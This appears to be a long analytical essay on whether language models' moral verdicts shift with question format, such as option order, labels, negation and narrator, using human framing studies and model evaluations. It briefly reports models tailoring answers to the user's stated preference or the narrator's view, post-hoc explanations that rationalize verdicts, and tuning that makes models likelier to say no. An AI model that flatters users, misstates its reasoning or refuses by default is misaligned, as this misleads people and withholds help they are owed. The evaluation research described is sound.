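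Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008), concludes from effects like these that moral intuitions are unreliable. If presentation can reverse an intuition, and people can't tell which of their intuitions it has reversed, they need independent support before they can trust any of them. Joanna Demaree-Cotton replies in *Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?* (2016) that reliability depends on how often the reversals happen. A statistically significant difference between two groups can arise when framing changes the answers of only a small minority, and Demaree-Cotton argues that the measured effects are too small to support Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion.

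The size of the effect varies a lot, even for one problem. McKenzie and colleagues gave a slightly modified disease problem to people who answered under both wordings, and found a much smaller effect than Tversky and Kahneman had. The certain programme was chosen by 71% under the lives-saved wording and 55% under the deaths wording, and about 20% of people changed their choice. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, and people who see both wordings in a row may try to be consistent. If the problem had a right answer, everyone who switched would have been wrong once, so at least 10% of the answers would have been wrong. That error rate may be tolerable in a philosophical intuition, but a clinic deciding whether to send letters would probably want a lower one.

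Demaree-Cotton argues that flips are fairly rare, which doesn't support the idea that they are justified. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, goes further and suggests that Bermúdez's defence may extend to many of the classic experiments. But anyone who uses that defence has to name the moral reason in each case, and nobody seems to have a good candidate for why the order of two trolley cases should matter.

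### The same changes put to people and to models

If a change of format carries information that competent readers use, people, not just models, should respond to it. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) tested both in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* They had people recruited online and five open models rate how offensive some texts were and classify the emotion in others. They then reordered the labels, misspelled them, replaced them with synonyms, changed how finely the scale was divided, or added a sentence such as a request to be careful. For each version of each item, they collected ten human answers and 100 from each model, and measured how far the distribution of answers shifted from that of the original version, with 0 meaning no shift.

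Ten answers are few, so the human figures contain a lot of chance variation. Even a trivial change of conjunction in the instructions produced a distance of 0.31 or 0.32 for people, which serves as a rough noise floor. The figures for some of the changes were:

| Change | People | Five models |
|---|---|---|
| Different conjunction (both tasks) | 0.31–0.32 | 0.02–0.10 |
| Reversed label order (offensiveness) | 0.32 | 0.18–0.48 |
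| Synonyms for the labels (emotion) | 0.44 | 0.35–0.48 |

Li and colleagues conclude that new labels shift both people and models, while typos and reversed label order affect people less. Still, in the statistical tests, reversing the labels significantly shifted people's offensiveness ratings, and a misspelled label shifted their emotion ratings. Asking people to be careful also shifted their emotion ratings but barely moved the models.

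The human results fit the view that format matters when it carries information. New labels change the question slightly, because even near-synonyms differ in meaning, but reversing the order of the same labels leaves the choice unchanged. The models' large response to reversed order is therefore hard to justify on this view. That response may be smaller in current models, since these five were small or fairly old, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama was the steadiest of them.

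### Advice that is safe for some users

The best case for letting a verdict vary is that users differ. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer general questions about health and money. A language model acting as judge scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once without any information about the user and once with a user profile written by someone with professional experience in the field. In the paper's example, a user asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the model recommends a moderate calorie deficit. That advice is fine for a healthy 27-year-old runner but could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

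The same answers scored about 5 ("safe") without a profile and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users. No experts checked the judge model's ratings, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but scores dropped for all three models and in both subjects.

Two people who send the same words may therefore need different answers. But the 17-year-old's medical history is part of the case, and format matters here only if it reveals that history. In their second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the user to the question, such as income or debts. Even with five facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose only from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. If five plainly stated facts help so little, the order of two options will hardly help. Wording might reveal a bit more, because slang can suggest that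 a teenager is writing, but a model that inferred anorexia from slang would usually be wrong.

Researchers can separate the influence of format from that of content by averaging over formats while they change the case, and models do still respond to the content. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked 22 models each dilemma 60 times, using three question forms, two option orders and ten repetitions. They then altered the story, for example by turning anonymous hostages into the decision-maker's family. Most of the shifts made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the action that broke a moral rule. In a survey of 132 people, the average shifts were 8 to 12 points.

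But some of Sauter and Schirmer's changes are hard to classify. One version adds the victims' terrified screams, and another spells out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent. Neither changes the outcomes. Bermúdez could say that such details make a real value vivid. On the information view, they should count only if they give the model information it could not already have inferred.

### How much a format can justify

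The information view can be made precise. Let C be some fact that matters to the verdict, such as that the person asking is the patient's own doctor. By Bayes' rule, the odds of C after seeing the format are the odds before, multiplied by

P(format | C) / P(format | not C).

Suppose the probability of C starts at 50%. If the patient's doctor uses a certain format twice as often as other people do, seeing that format raises the probability to 67%. If the doctor uses it only 1.02 times as often, the probability rises to 50.5%.

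A switch from "A" and "B" to "1" and "2" surely belongs with the second figure, if it carries any information at all. Some programmers prefer letters and others prefer numbers, and it is hard to see why this preference would be related to the danger to a patient's co-workers. So this view does not justify a change in verdict when only the option labels change. It gives more support for a change when the question goes from an open request for advice to a demand for one word, or when the narrator changes from the doctor to the patient.

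Even then, the information has to be strong enough to change the verdict, and the verdict has to move in the direction the information supports. In the example of the program that sends letters automatically, the demand for one word was a reason for more caution. If a model became more willing to disclose when it had to answer in one word, its verdict would depend on the format but, by this argument, would move in the wrong direction.

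The information also loses its value when people have a reason to fake it. Sher and McKenzie's speakers had nothing to gain from how they described a die, but a person who wants permission can gain from how they word a question. Leong and Lim (2018) asked whether people change how they frame things, and what they infer from framing, when the speaker's and listener's interests conflict. If users learn that the clinic's assistant trusts questions that read like a doctor's note, other people will start writing that way. The ratio above then falls toward 1, and the assistant should stop giving the style any weight. It would do better to ask who the user is and how they will use the answer, or to rely on what the clinic has told it about where its questions come from.

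## The case that no stable verdict lies beneath the formats

The arguments so far have assumed that a model has a verdict on the clinic's case, and that a format can distort that verdict or give the model a good reason to revise it. A sceptic would reply that if a model permits the disclosure in one format and forbids it in another, it may have no view about the disclosure at all, only an answer produced by each format. We know about a model's verdicts mainly from its answers, and there is no obvious reason to think that one format shows the real verdict while the others hide it. If the sceptic is right, a flip is not a mistake, because the model has no underlying value to misreport. A developer who trained the model to answer consistently would be giving it a value it did not have before.

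### Political and cultural questionnaires

Much of the evidence for this view comes from questionnaires. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, four degrees of agreement and no neutral option. When the prompt listed the options but did not require a choice, four of the models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model failed to give one on about a quarter of the propositions.

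Röttger and colleagues then tested two models that did choose when pressed, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, with ten nearly identical wordings, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral on 14, although the temperature was 0. They also asked both models to write freely but take a clear side. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 propositions that it had mostly agreed with in multiple choice, and Mistral did the same with 23.

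No proposition moved from disagreement to agreement. Arbitrary answers would probably have moved in both directions, so this looks more like a bias in one of the formats. The models also gave the same answer on some propositions however the question was asked. Röttger and colleagues placed the models between a single stable persona and an endless supply of characters, and thought further training might make later models more consistent.

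*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether models have stable cultural values. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Reversing the order of the response scale, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

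Khan and colleagues also re-examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. They had the model compare lives from 11 countries in every possible pair. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but on a five-point scale that included one, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. They conclude that such outputs are largely constructed in response to how the question is put.

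However, answering "no preference" every time is very consistent. Perhaps GPT-4o does value the lives equally, and the forced choice made it break ties arbitrarily. Or perhaps it picks the middle of any scale that has one. A tester could check by asking it to compare ten lives with one, where "no preference" would be a strange answer. Khan and colleagues themselves say that stability may hold in particular circumstances and their results do not make this kind of evaluation fundamentally invalid.

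The strongest recent evidence for the sceptic is about personality and attitudes to risk. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separated a model's self-description from its tendency to favour one end of a scale. A personality test may include both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Suppose an anxious person rates their agreement with these as 4 and 2 out of 5. Half the difference between the ratings, added to the midpoint of 3, gives an anxiety score of 4. The ratings average 3, the midpoint, so there is no bias. If a model rates both items 4, its anxiety score is 3 and its bias is 1. Both ratings indicate agreement even though the statements point in opposite directions, much like answers of "no" to both a safety question and its negation.

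Across 56 models, this bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the differences between models on five personality traits, compared with 9 to 16% of the differences between people. If every model were equally calm, calmness would explain none of these differences, however firmly each model had it. But the models' trait scores also clustered near the midpoint, as one would expect if they reflected little of any real trait. Meyer and colleagues still warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. A questionnaire item about enjoying parties hardly applies to a computer program, whereas developers deliberately train models on what to refuse.

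### Whether models rank moral wrongs

If a model picks cheating as worse than cruelty to an animal, and cruelty to an animal as worse than disloyalty, it should pick cheating as worse than disloyalty. Choices that follow this rule are transitive, and only transitive choices fit a ranking from most to least wrong. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested five models for transitivity, with reasoning switched off. The models had to pick the worse of two scenarios, such as a student copying a classmate's exam answers and a boy throwing rocks at cows. The scenarios covered violations of seven moral principles, which form 21 pairs. Each model was tested on all 21 pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, which produced 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

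| Standard | All five models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fit one ranking, with at least 50% probability on every pair | 36 of 60 | 10 of 12 |
| Choices fit one ranking, with at least 90% probability on every pair | 8 of 60 | 6 of 12 |
| Choices fit a random mixture of several rankings | 13 of 60 | 5 of 12 |

There are 2,097,152 ways to choose one scenario from each of 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them, about one in 416, fit a ranking. If the models had chosen at random, hardly any of the 60 sets would have met the weakest standard, but 36 did. This is evidence against the sceptic's view that the answers are arbitrary. But a model that always picked the first scenario could also produce a perfect ranking if the tester always listed the principles in the same order.

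Reversing the order is therefore more revealing. It changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Even a swap of two neighbours in a list of seven counted as a change, but some changes were drastic. In one comparison for Grok, a model from xAI, physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least bad.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models produced nearly the same ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of these models, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set, and Wasson and colleagues call it an artefact of averaging.

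But averaging over both orders is also the usual way to cancel a position effect. The clinic's assistant in the earlier invented example leaned 55 to 45 toward "may not tell" and 60 to 40 toward the letter A, so it answers "may not tell" with a probability of 45% in one order and 65% in the other. The average is 55%, its actual leaning, which neither order shows on its own. A position effect also doesn't easily explain why four models from different companies agree. The models may have been ranking severity instead of principles, since people had rated the physical-harm scenarios as more severe than the disloyalty ones at every level. Even so, they were responding to what happened in the scenarios. The test gives the sceptic good reason to doubt that these models have a definite ranking of moral principles, but it also suggests they have rough leanings that a single format can hide.

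### Preferences that people construct

People's preferences can also depend on how they have to answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Possible outcomes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance to win $4, 1% chance to lose $1 | 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = $3.95 |
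| Long shot | 33% chance to win $16, 67% chance to lose $2 | 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = $3.94 |

About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If a person places one value on each bet, they should set a higher price on the bet they would rather play. But 127 of the students (73%) asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

Carelessness does not explain these reversals. In an interview transcript, Lichtenstein questions a student who chose the safer of two bets all three times, yet priced it at 400 points each time and the rejected bet at 500, 650 and 550. Lichtenstein and Slovic later repeated the experiment with real money in a Las Vegas casino, as they report in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972). Gamblers chose the safer of two favourable bets 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they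 put a higher price on the other bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, but not by enough. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Slovic later argued, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), that people often construct a preference while answering instead of reporting one they already have. On this view, a model might forbid the clinic's disclosure when it has to answer yes or no, yet rate it as less wrong than something it permits, without either answer reflecting a verdict it already had.

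But people construct their preferences only within limits. Hardly anyone would prefer a 33% chance of $4 to a 33% chance of $16, however the question was asked. The reversals appear when one bet is better in one respect and worse in another, and they follow a pattern. In a second experiment, of the two amounts at stake, only the possible win affected the students' prices and only the possible loss affected their choices. If models are similar, their verdicts should be the same in every format on clear cases and vary predictably with the format on cases like the clinic's.

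Some apparent reversals are not contradictions, because a person can find an action acceptable and still prefer a different one. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) posed 1,079 dilemmas with one, two, three or six possible actions. GPT-4o rarely chose the action that expressed respect for sanctity when there were alternatives, but agreed to it fairly often when it was the only action offered.

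### Character and situation

Some philosophers are sceptical about human character for similar reasons. Situationism is the view that situations explain much of the behaviour we usually attribute to character. Its best-known defenders in philosophy are Gilbert Harman, in *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002).

Both discuss the Good Samaritan study, which John Darley and Daniel Batson published as *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973). Darley and Batson sent 40 seminary students, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those in a moderate hurry and 10% of those who thought they were late. Some of the students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan,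 in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger. They helped more often than the others (53% against 29%), but with so few students the difference was not statistically significant.

Harman concluded that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. Doris accepts narrow traits, such as honesty in one kind of situation, but doubts that they usually add up to general ones. On his account, a model could be protective of confidentiality when answering yes/no questions without being protective of it in general.

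Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, brought this debate to language models. They put short, irrelevant stories, such as one about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral scenarios. In scenarios with a clearly better option, unpleasant stories lowered one small Llama model's probability of choosing that option by about 30 percentage points. The effects were smaller for GPT-4.1, the largest model they tested.

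The Good Samaritan study has an important limitation as evidence against character, because Darley and Batson observed each student only once and so could not tell whether an individual's behaviour followed a pattern. The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda, with colleagues, looked for such patterns by recording how children at a summer camp behaved when, for example, another child teased them or an adult warned them. One child might be unusually aggressive toward adults who gave warnings but not toward other children, while another did the opposite. These differences tended to recur over the summer. In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995), Mischel and Shoda argue that stable patterns of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour" are part of what a personality is.

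Suppose the clinic's assistant permits disclosure in 30% of cases when it answers freely and in 50% when it must say yes or no, month after month. On Mischel and Shoda's account, this difference could itself be a stable fact about the model, and a developer could use it to predict what the model will do. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) supports a similar view. It found that models' questionnaire profiles contain stable information about each model, even though they also vary with the language and form of the response.

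But a stable pattern doesn't have to express a value. Teasing matters to a child and is a reason to be angry. The assistant's pattern might be "if 'may tell' is option A, then permit", which could be just as stable but has nothing to do with confidentiality. Meyer and colleagues found that response biases are stable within each model too. So regular variation shows that the answers aren't arbitrary, but a tester still has to ask whether the model is responding to something that matters.

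William Fleeson replied to situationism by looking at people's average behaviour. In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), he had people report their behaviour several times a day for two to three weeks. The same person was often quiet at one time and outgoing at another, so a single report was weak evidence of what they were like, but their average was very stable. Fleeson therefore treats a trait as a distribution of behaviour, with a centre and a spread.

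The equivalent for a model is its stance, meaning which side it takes on a case and how strongly, estimated across many equivalent formats. If the assistant forbids the disclosure in 80 of 100 such formats and permits it in the other 20, it leans fairly strongly against telling the employer. On Fleeson's account, we could say that the model values confidentiality to some degree. This does not help a patient whose clinic uses one of the other 20 formats, so the argument from fairness still applies.

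Some evidence suggests that averages are stable in models too. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) had seven models answer two questionnaires about values while playing 200 random people, then repeated this with two new sets of 200. The average answers from the three sets correlated at about 0.99. But every set used the same questionnaires and the same kind of rating scale. A model that favours high numbers will do so in all three sets, which is enough to make the averages agree.

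### What the sceptic predicts

A tester can avoid this problem by comparing methods that do not share a bias. For example, the tester could estimate a model's stance on 200 contested dilemmas in three ways:

- by averaging A/B choices over both orders, which largely cancels a pull toward one letter;
- by averaging yes/no questions with their negated versions, which largely cancels a pull toward "no";
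- by reading free answers, which involve neither letters nor a required "yes" or "no".

The methods have to be compared case by case, because a model can forbid equally often under two methods while forbidding different things. If it forbids 60% of the cases under each method and the two sets of verdicts are otherwise unrelated, they will still agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases by chance. If the model has stances, agreement should be well above that, and the cases it forbids most firmly under one method should be the ones it forbids most firmly under the others. The sceptic predicts that verdicts from formats designed to avoid each other's biases will agree on contested cases no more often than chance.

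## Which differences in a question should leave the verdict alone

To compare verdicts across formats, a tester needs a list of formats that count as equivalent. The three camps first disagree about this list. Defenders of invariance want a long one, people who think format carries information want a shorter one, and sceptics suspect that whoever writes the list is deciding what the model's verdict will be.

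### Invariance and equivariance

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, give definitions that a tester can use. Let *f* be the model, *x* a question and *g* a change to the question. The model is invariant to the change if

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*.

For example, if *g* replaces "tell" with "inform" in the clinic's yes/no question, a model that answered "no" should still answer "no".

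The model is equivariant if

*f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*′(*f*(*x*)) for every *x*,

where *g*′ is a matching change to the reply. If *g* turns "May the assistant tell the employer?" into "Would it be wrong for the assistant to tell the employer?", then *g*′ exchanges "yes" and "no". If *g* reverses the A/B options, *g*′ exchanges the letters. Format invariance concerns verdicts, not replies, so it requires the same reply after some changes and a different reply after others.

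Pres and colleagues cover both requirements with a consistency function, which scores a pair of questions and their replies. The tester specifies a relation *R* between the questions and a relation *S* that should then hold between the replies. The score is −1 if *R* holds and *S* does not, and 0 otherwise. For the clinic, *R* could be "one question negates the other" and *S* could be "one reply is yes and the other is no". A model that answers "no" to both questions scores −1.

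Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, and *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applies it to language models. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) lists changes and their expected effects. For example, substituting a synonym should leave the output unchanged, while adding a negation should reverse or adjust it.

The tester also has to decide what counts as the same output. "No" and "No, the patient hasn't agreed to it" differ in wording but give the same verdict. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) allows "equal" to mean the same wording, the same meaning, the same answer or the same distribution of answers.

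The distribution matters because replies vary by chance. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, one reply from each format disagreed less often than two replies from the second format. The average consistency score can therefore be better when the format matters than when it makes no difference. Comparing the probabilities avoids this problem. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) uses total variation distance, which for two possible verdicts is |*p* − *q*|, or 0.3 in that example.

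A model's verdict on a case is format-invariant, within a tolerance ε, if the model's probability of forbidding the disclosure differs by at most ε between any two formats that have no relevant differences. A tester might set ε at 0.05.

A model that holds a value should also change its verdict when something relevant changes. Pres and colleagues describe rules under which replies stay the same within a class of inputs and change in a prescribed way between classes. Two clinics with the same privacy policy should get the same verdict, while clinics with different policies may get different ones. But the formulas don't specify which changes are relevant. A tester who leaves a change out of *R* will never detect a fault involving that change, because the score is 0 whenever *R* does not hold.

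### Eight changes of format

The table gives the relation that a model with settled values should show after each change to the clinic's question.

| Change | What the model should do | What the change can convey | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels, such as 1 and 2 | Give the same verdict with the new symbol | Almost nothing | Labels with a meaning, such as + and − |
| Reversed options | Give the same verdict with the other letter | Perhaps which option is the default | "None of the above" moves to the top |
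| Negated question | Give the same verdict with the opposite word | The asker has thought of an objection | The two questions are not exact opposites |
| Paraphrase | Give the same verdict with the same word | The asker's attitude or expertise | Near-synonyms that differ in moral weight |
| Different narrator | Give the same verdict on the same act | Who is asking and what they know | The model becomes the one who acts |
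| Added examples | Give the same verdict if they only show how to reply | The standard that the asker wants applied | Past decisions that may be precedents |
| No option to decline | Keep its side wherever it had taken one | The asker needs an answer | Too little information for either answer |
| A or B instead of advice | Pick the option that matches its advice | How the asker will use the answer | Its advice is not among the options |

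In the row on negation, two "no" answers do not always contradict each other. If the assistant is permitted but not obliged to tell the employer, "no" is the right answer both to "Must it tell?" and to "Must it keep silent?" Someone can also neither approve nor oppose an action. Haonan Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* compares "approve" with "oppose" and states its assumption that they are meant as opposites. "May it tell?" and "Would it be wrong to tell?" are a safer pair.

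Even when two questions are exact opposites, contradictory answers may come from poor logic and have little to do with values. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of logic questions correctly in their original form, but was consistent across all reworded versions for only 60.3% of them.

Paraphrases are hard to classify in bulk. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva rewrote personal conflicts from an internet forum where people ask "Am I the asshole?" One rewrite asks "Am I at fault?" instead, but a person can be at fault for a small mistake without being an asshole. One supposedly trivial edit removed the narrator's age, height and weight from a dispute about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. Those details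 probably mattered in that dispute, though they would be trivial in most others.

A new narrator can change the question even more. Two reviewers checked 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's altered stories and agreed that the core conflict had survived in every one, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a change of viewpoint can affect who seems responsible, what they seem to have intended, and how close the people seem to be. *ABHBench* (2026) replaced "You are an android" with a third-person description, kept the dialogue and the choices word for word, and found that models changed how often they chose to shoot. This need not be inconsistent, since a doctor may be unwilling to break a confidence herself yet not condemn a colleague who does. To test the effect of the narrator alone, the tester should keep the same person acting and change only who tells the story.

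Models may also side with whoever is speaking, which would be much harder to defend. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), replies went along with the narrator's account in 13 of 36 first-person versions and 7 of 36 third-person versions of comparable situations. With so few cases, this difference could be due to chance.

The rule about declining applies to each case separately. Suppose a model that may decline forbids the disclosure in 50 of 100 cases, permits it in 20 and declines in 30. When it can no longer decline, it should give the same verdict in the 70 cases it decided, but it could forbid or permit the disclosure in the other 30. It could therefore forbid 50 to 80 disclosures without contradicting itself, and a tester who saw only the totals could not tell whether it had contradicted itself.

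There is some evidence that adding an option changes how models choose among the others. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios, then added a third with a lower expected return and a higher risk than either. Nobody should want the third portfolio, but adding it changed every model's odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The models had to answer with one letter and could not reason first.

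### Criteria for mere format

A change to a question is merely a change of format if it gives no reason to change the verdict. This definition is correct, but a tester may not know what counts as a reason, so a practical criterion should be easier to apply.

A change to a question can be more than mere format even if the facts of the case and the available actions stay the same, because it may remind the model of something it overlooked. Suppose one version of the clinic's question mentions the forklift and another adds that a forklift can crush a co-worker. The facts are the same, since the model could have worked out the danger itself, but if it had overlooked the danger, it should reconsider. The versions in which Sauter and Schirmer spelled out the harm prevented are reminders of this kind.

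The criterion also leaves out some changes that should make no difference. Shaw and colleagues put a story about a picnic before a moral scenario, which adds a new but irrelevant fact. They had to select such stories by hand, using moral judgement to decide what was irrelevant. For instance, they removed any about a death in the family, because grief might excuse a person from ordinary duties, and any that taught a moral lesson.

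Another criterion, based on information leakage, treats a change as mere format if it reveals nothing about who is asking or why. But a question can reveal things about the asker that should not affect the verdict. If the doctor adds "I would really like to send this letter", the sentence reveals what she wants but nothing about the danger to the patient's co-workers. Pres and colleagues define sycophancy as giving answers that follow the user's preference when two questions have the same meaning but reveal different preferences. They also want a model to ignore a user's background when it has no bearing on the task. In their view, a model may adapt to the values of a user's group only if the user has described themselves as a member or agreed to that description.

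It is harder to decide whether other people's opinions should change the verdict. Models were more likely to blame the narrator when Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added sentences such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". That could be a sensible response to evidence, since the people consulted may know the situation, or a response to social pressure.

A third approach is to show the model both questions and both answers, and count the difference as mere format if the model would not defend it. But models may defend or abandon almost any difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the moral vocabulary and confidence of models' explanations shifted with the format of the task. They conclude that the explanations rationalize a verdict and are not a reliable guide to how the model reached it. A model could defend an effect of option order by claiming that the first option is normally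 the default. It could also abandon a justified difference. In the earlier example of a program that sends a letter as soon as it gets a "yes", a more cautious answer was justified, but the model might simply apologize if accused of inconsistency.

The criteria work better together. A tester can safely treat a change as format if it leaves the facts and actions the same, reveals nothing relevant about the asker, and is not something the model would defend as a reason for a different verdict. New labels and reversed options nearly always meet all three conditions. A new narrator, added examples, or a demand for A or B often does not, so a tester needs further evidence before treating those changes as format.

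### When two answers are equally good

*Picking and Choosing* (Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser, 1977) distinguishes choosing, which people do for reasons, from picking, which they do when they are strictly indifferent. A shopper who picks one of several identical soup cans isn't inconsistent for taking a different one the next day. Similarly, a model that finds "may tell" and "may not tell" equally good can give either answer without fault. If it forbids the disclosure half the time in each format, its flip rate is 50%, but its noise floor is also 50%, and |*p* − *q*| is 0.

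However, a model with consistent preferences can still let the format settle its ties by favouring a particular label. Buchanan and Foster tested this by offering models the same portfolio as both option A and option B. On average, GPT-4o chose its favoured label about 99.5% of the time. Yet it ranked different portfolios consistently, and always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk.

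Buchanan and Foster point out that breaking ties by position does no harm when the two options are identical. But the clinic's options are different and at most equally good, since one exposes the patient's diagnosis and the other leaves co-workers at risk. If the model breaks a tie between them by position, the argument from fairness still applies, even though each verdict may be faultless. A developer could give the model a fixed rule for such cases or have it say that the case is too close to call.

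Huang gives a way to tell a harmless tie from a systematic push. Let θ be the model's stance on a scale from −1 to 1, estimated by having it rate how acceptable each action is. In the clinic's case, let a positive θ favour telling the employer. If one format pushes toward disclosure and its counterpart pushes equally hard against it, the probabilities of permitting disclosure in the two formats are

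σ((θ + *m*) / *s*) and σ((θ − *m*) / *s*),

where σ(*u*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*)). Here *m* is the strength of the push, and *s* measures how gradually the verdict changes as the stance changes. Suppose both are 0.2. At an exact tie (θ = 0), the model permits disclosure 73% of the time in one format and 27% in the other. When it strongly favours disclosure (θ = 1), the figures are 99.8% and 98.2%, so the same push has almost no effect. Without any push, both figures at the tie would be 50%.

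The formula also implies that the format determines the likelier verdict whenever θ lies between −*m* and *m*. A push of 0.2 therefore decides every case from −0.2 to 0.2, not just the single point where the options are exactly tied. A tester can check for an exact tie by making one option slightly better, for example by adding that the patient has already had a seizure at work. If the options were exactly tied, the model should now favour telling the employer in both formats. If the format still determines the verdict, the tie was not exact, and either the format has a push of its own or the model's values are too vague to settle the case.

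A test of only clear cases could miss the push toward "yes" or "no". In Huang's study, GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash both showed almost no overall bias between the two answers. For GPT-5.4-mini, 17 of the 18 dilemmas were close to a tie, so its result is good evidence of steadiness. For Gemini 3 Flash, only three dilemmas were close to a tie, and Huang attributes its result to two large pushes in opposite directions.

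### Evidence on the disputed changes

Sometimes researchers cannot tell from a model's answers whether it was right to respond to the format. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models for a person's top choices from a ranking that contained ties, so more than one answer could be correct. Models handled the same ambiguity differently depending on the prompt's wording. The researchers take no position on whether the models lacked a stable answer or were adapting to what each prompt seemed to call for.

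Researchers could test whether a difference in format should matter by asking people who know the purpose of the question. Suppose doctors permit the disclosure in 45% of cases when someone asks for their advice, but in 25% when they must choose A or B on a form. A researcher could then tell a second group of doctors who will read the answer and what will happen next. If the gap disappears, the first group had been using the format as a clue to the purpose. A model that has been told the purpose should then show no gap either. If it still shows one, the format is biasing it.

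If the gap remains, the two formats may be different questions, for example because advice can include asking the patient for consent. But people can be biased too. The order of trolley cases affected even professional philosophers' judgments, and knowing why somebody was asking would not have made that order relevant. If informed people also change their answers with the format, this is evidence that the format is relevant, but we still need to identify the reason.

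The model may give a reason for its verdict to differ between formats. Pres and colleagues describe a test of whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the answer. The tester changes the factor presented as decisive in the reasoning and sees whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose the clinic's assistant advises a doctor to tell the employer, but answers "may not tell" when a program requires it to choose A or B, explaining that nobody will review the answer before the letter goes out. The tester can keep the A/B format but add that a doctor will review every answer, or ask for open-ended advice but add that the letter will go out automatically.

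If the explanation is right, the assistant should permit the disclosure in both formats when a doctor will review the answer, and forbid it in both when nobody will. If it still answers "may not tell" to every A/B question, the lack of review did not decide the verdict. The tester should use the reason from the assistant's original reply, because once the assistant has seen both answers, it may look for a reason that reconciles them. A reason can pass this test and still be a bad one. For example, the assistant might consistently treat option A as the clinic's default, and the tester would need to ask the clinic whether it is.

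## How far wording, order, labels and examples move the verdict

Researchers measure the effect of a format change in two main ways. Some count how many answers flip, and others report the percentage-point change in how often a model gives a certain answer. The second measure can hide flips in opposite directions because they cancel out.

### Yes, no and inaction

Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. Do you leave the call to help? Do you stay on the call instead of helping? Answering "no" to both is a contradiction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* uses these questions to illustrate a finding from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). Cheung, Maier and Lieder tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 for that paper, all from 2023 or 2024.

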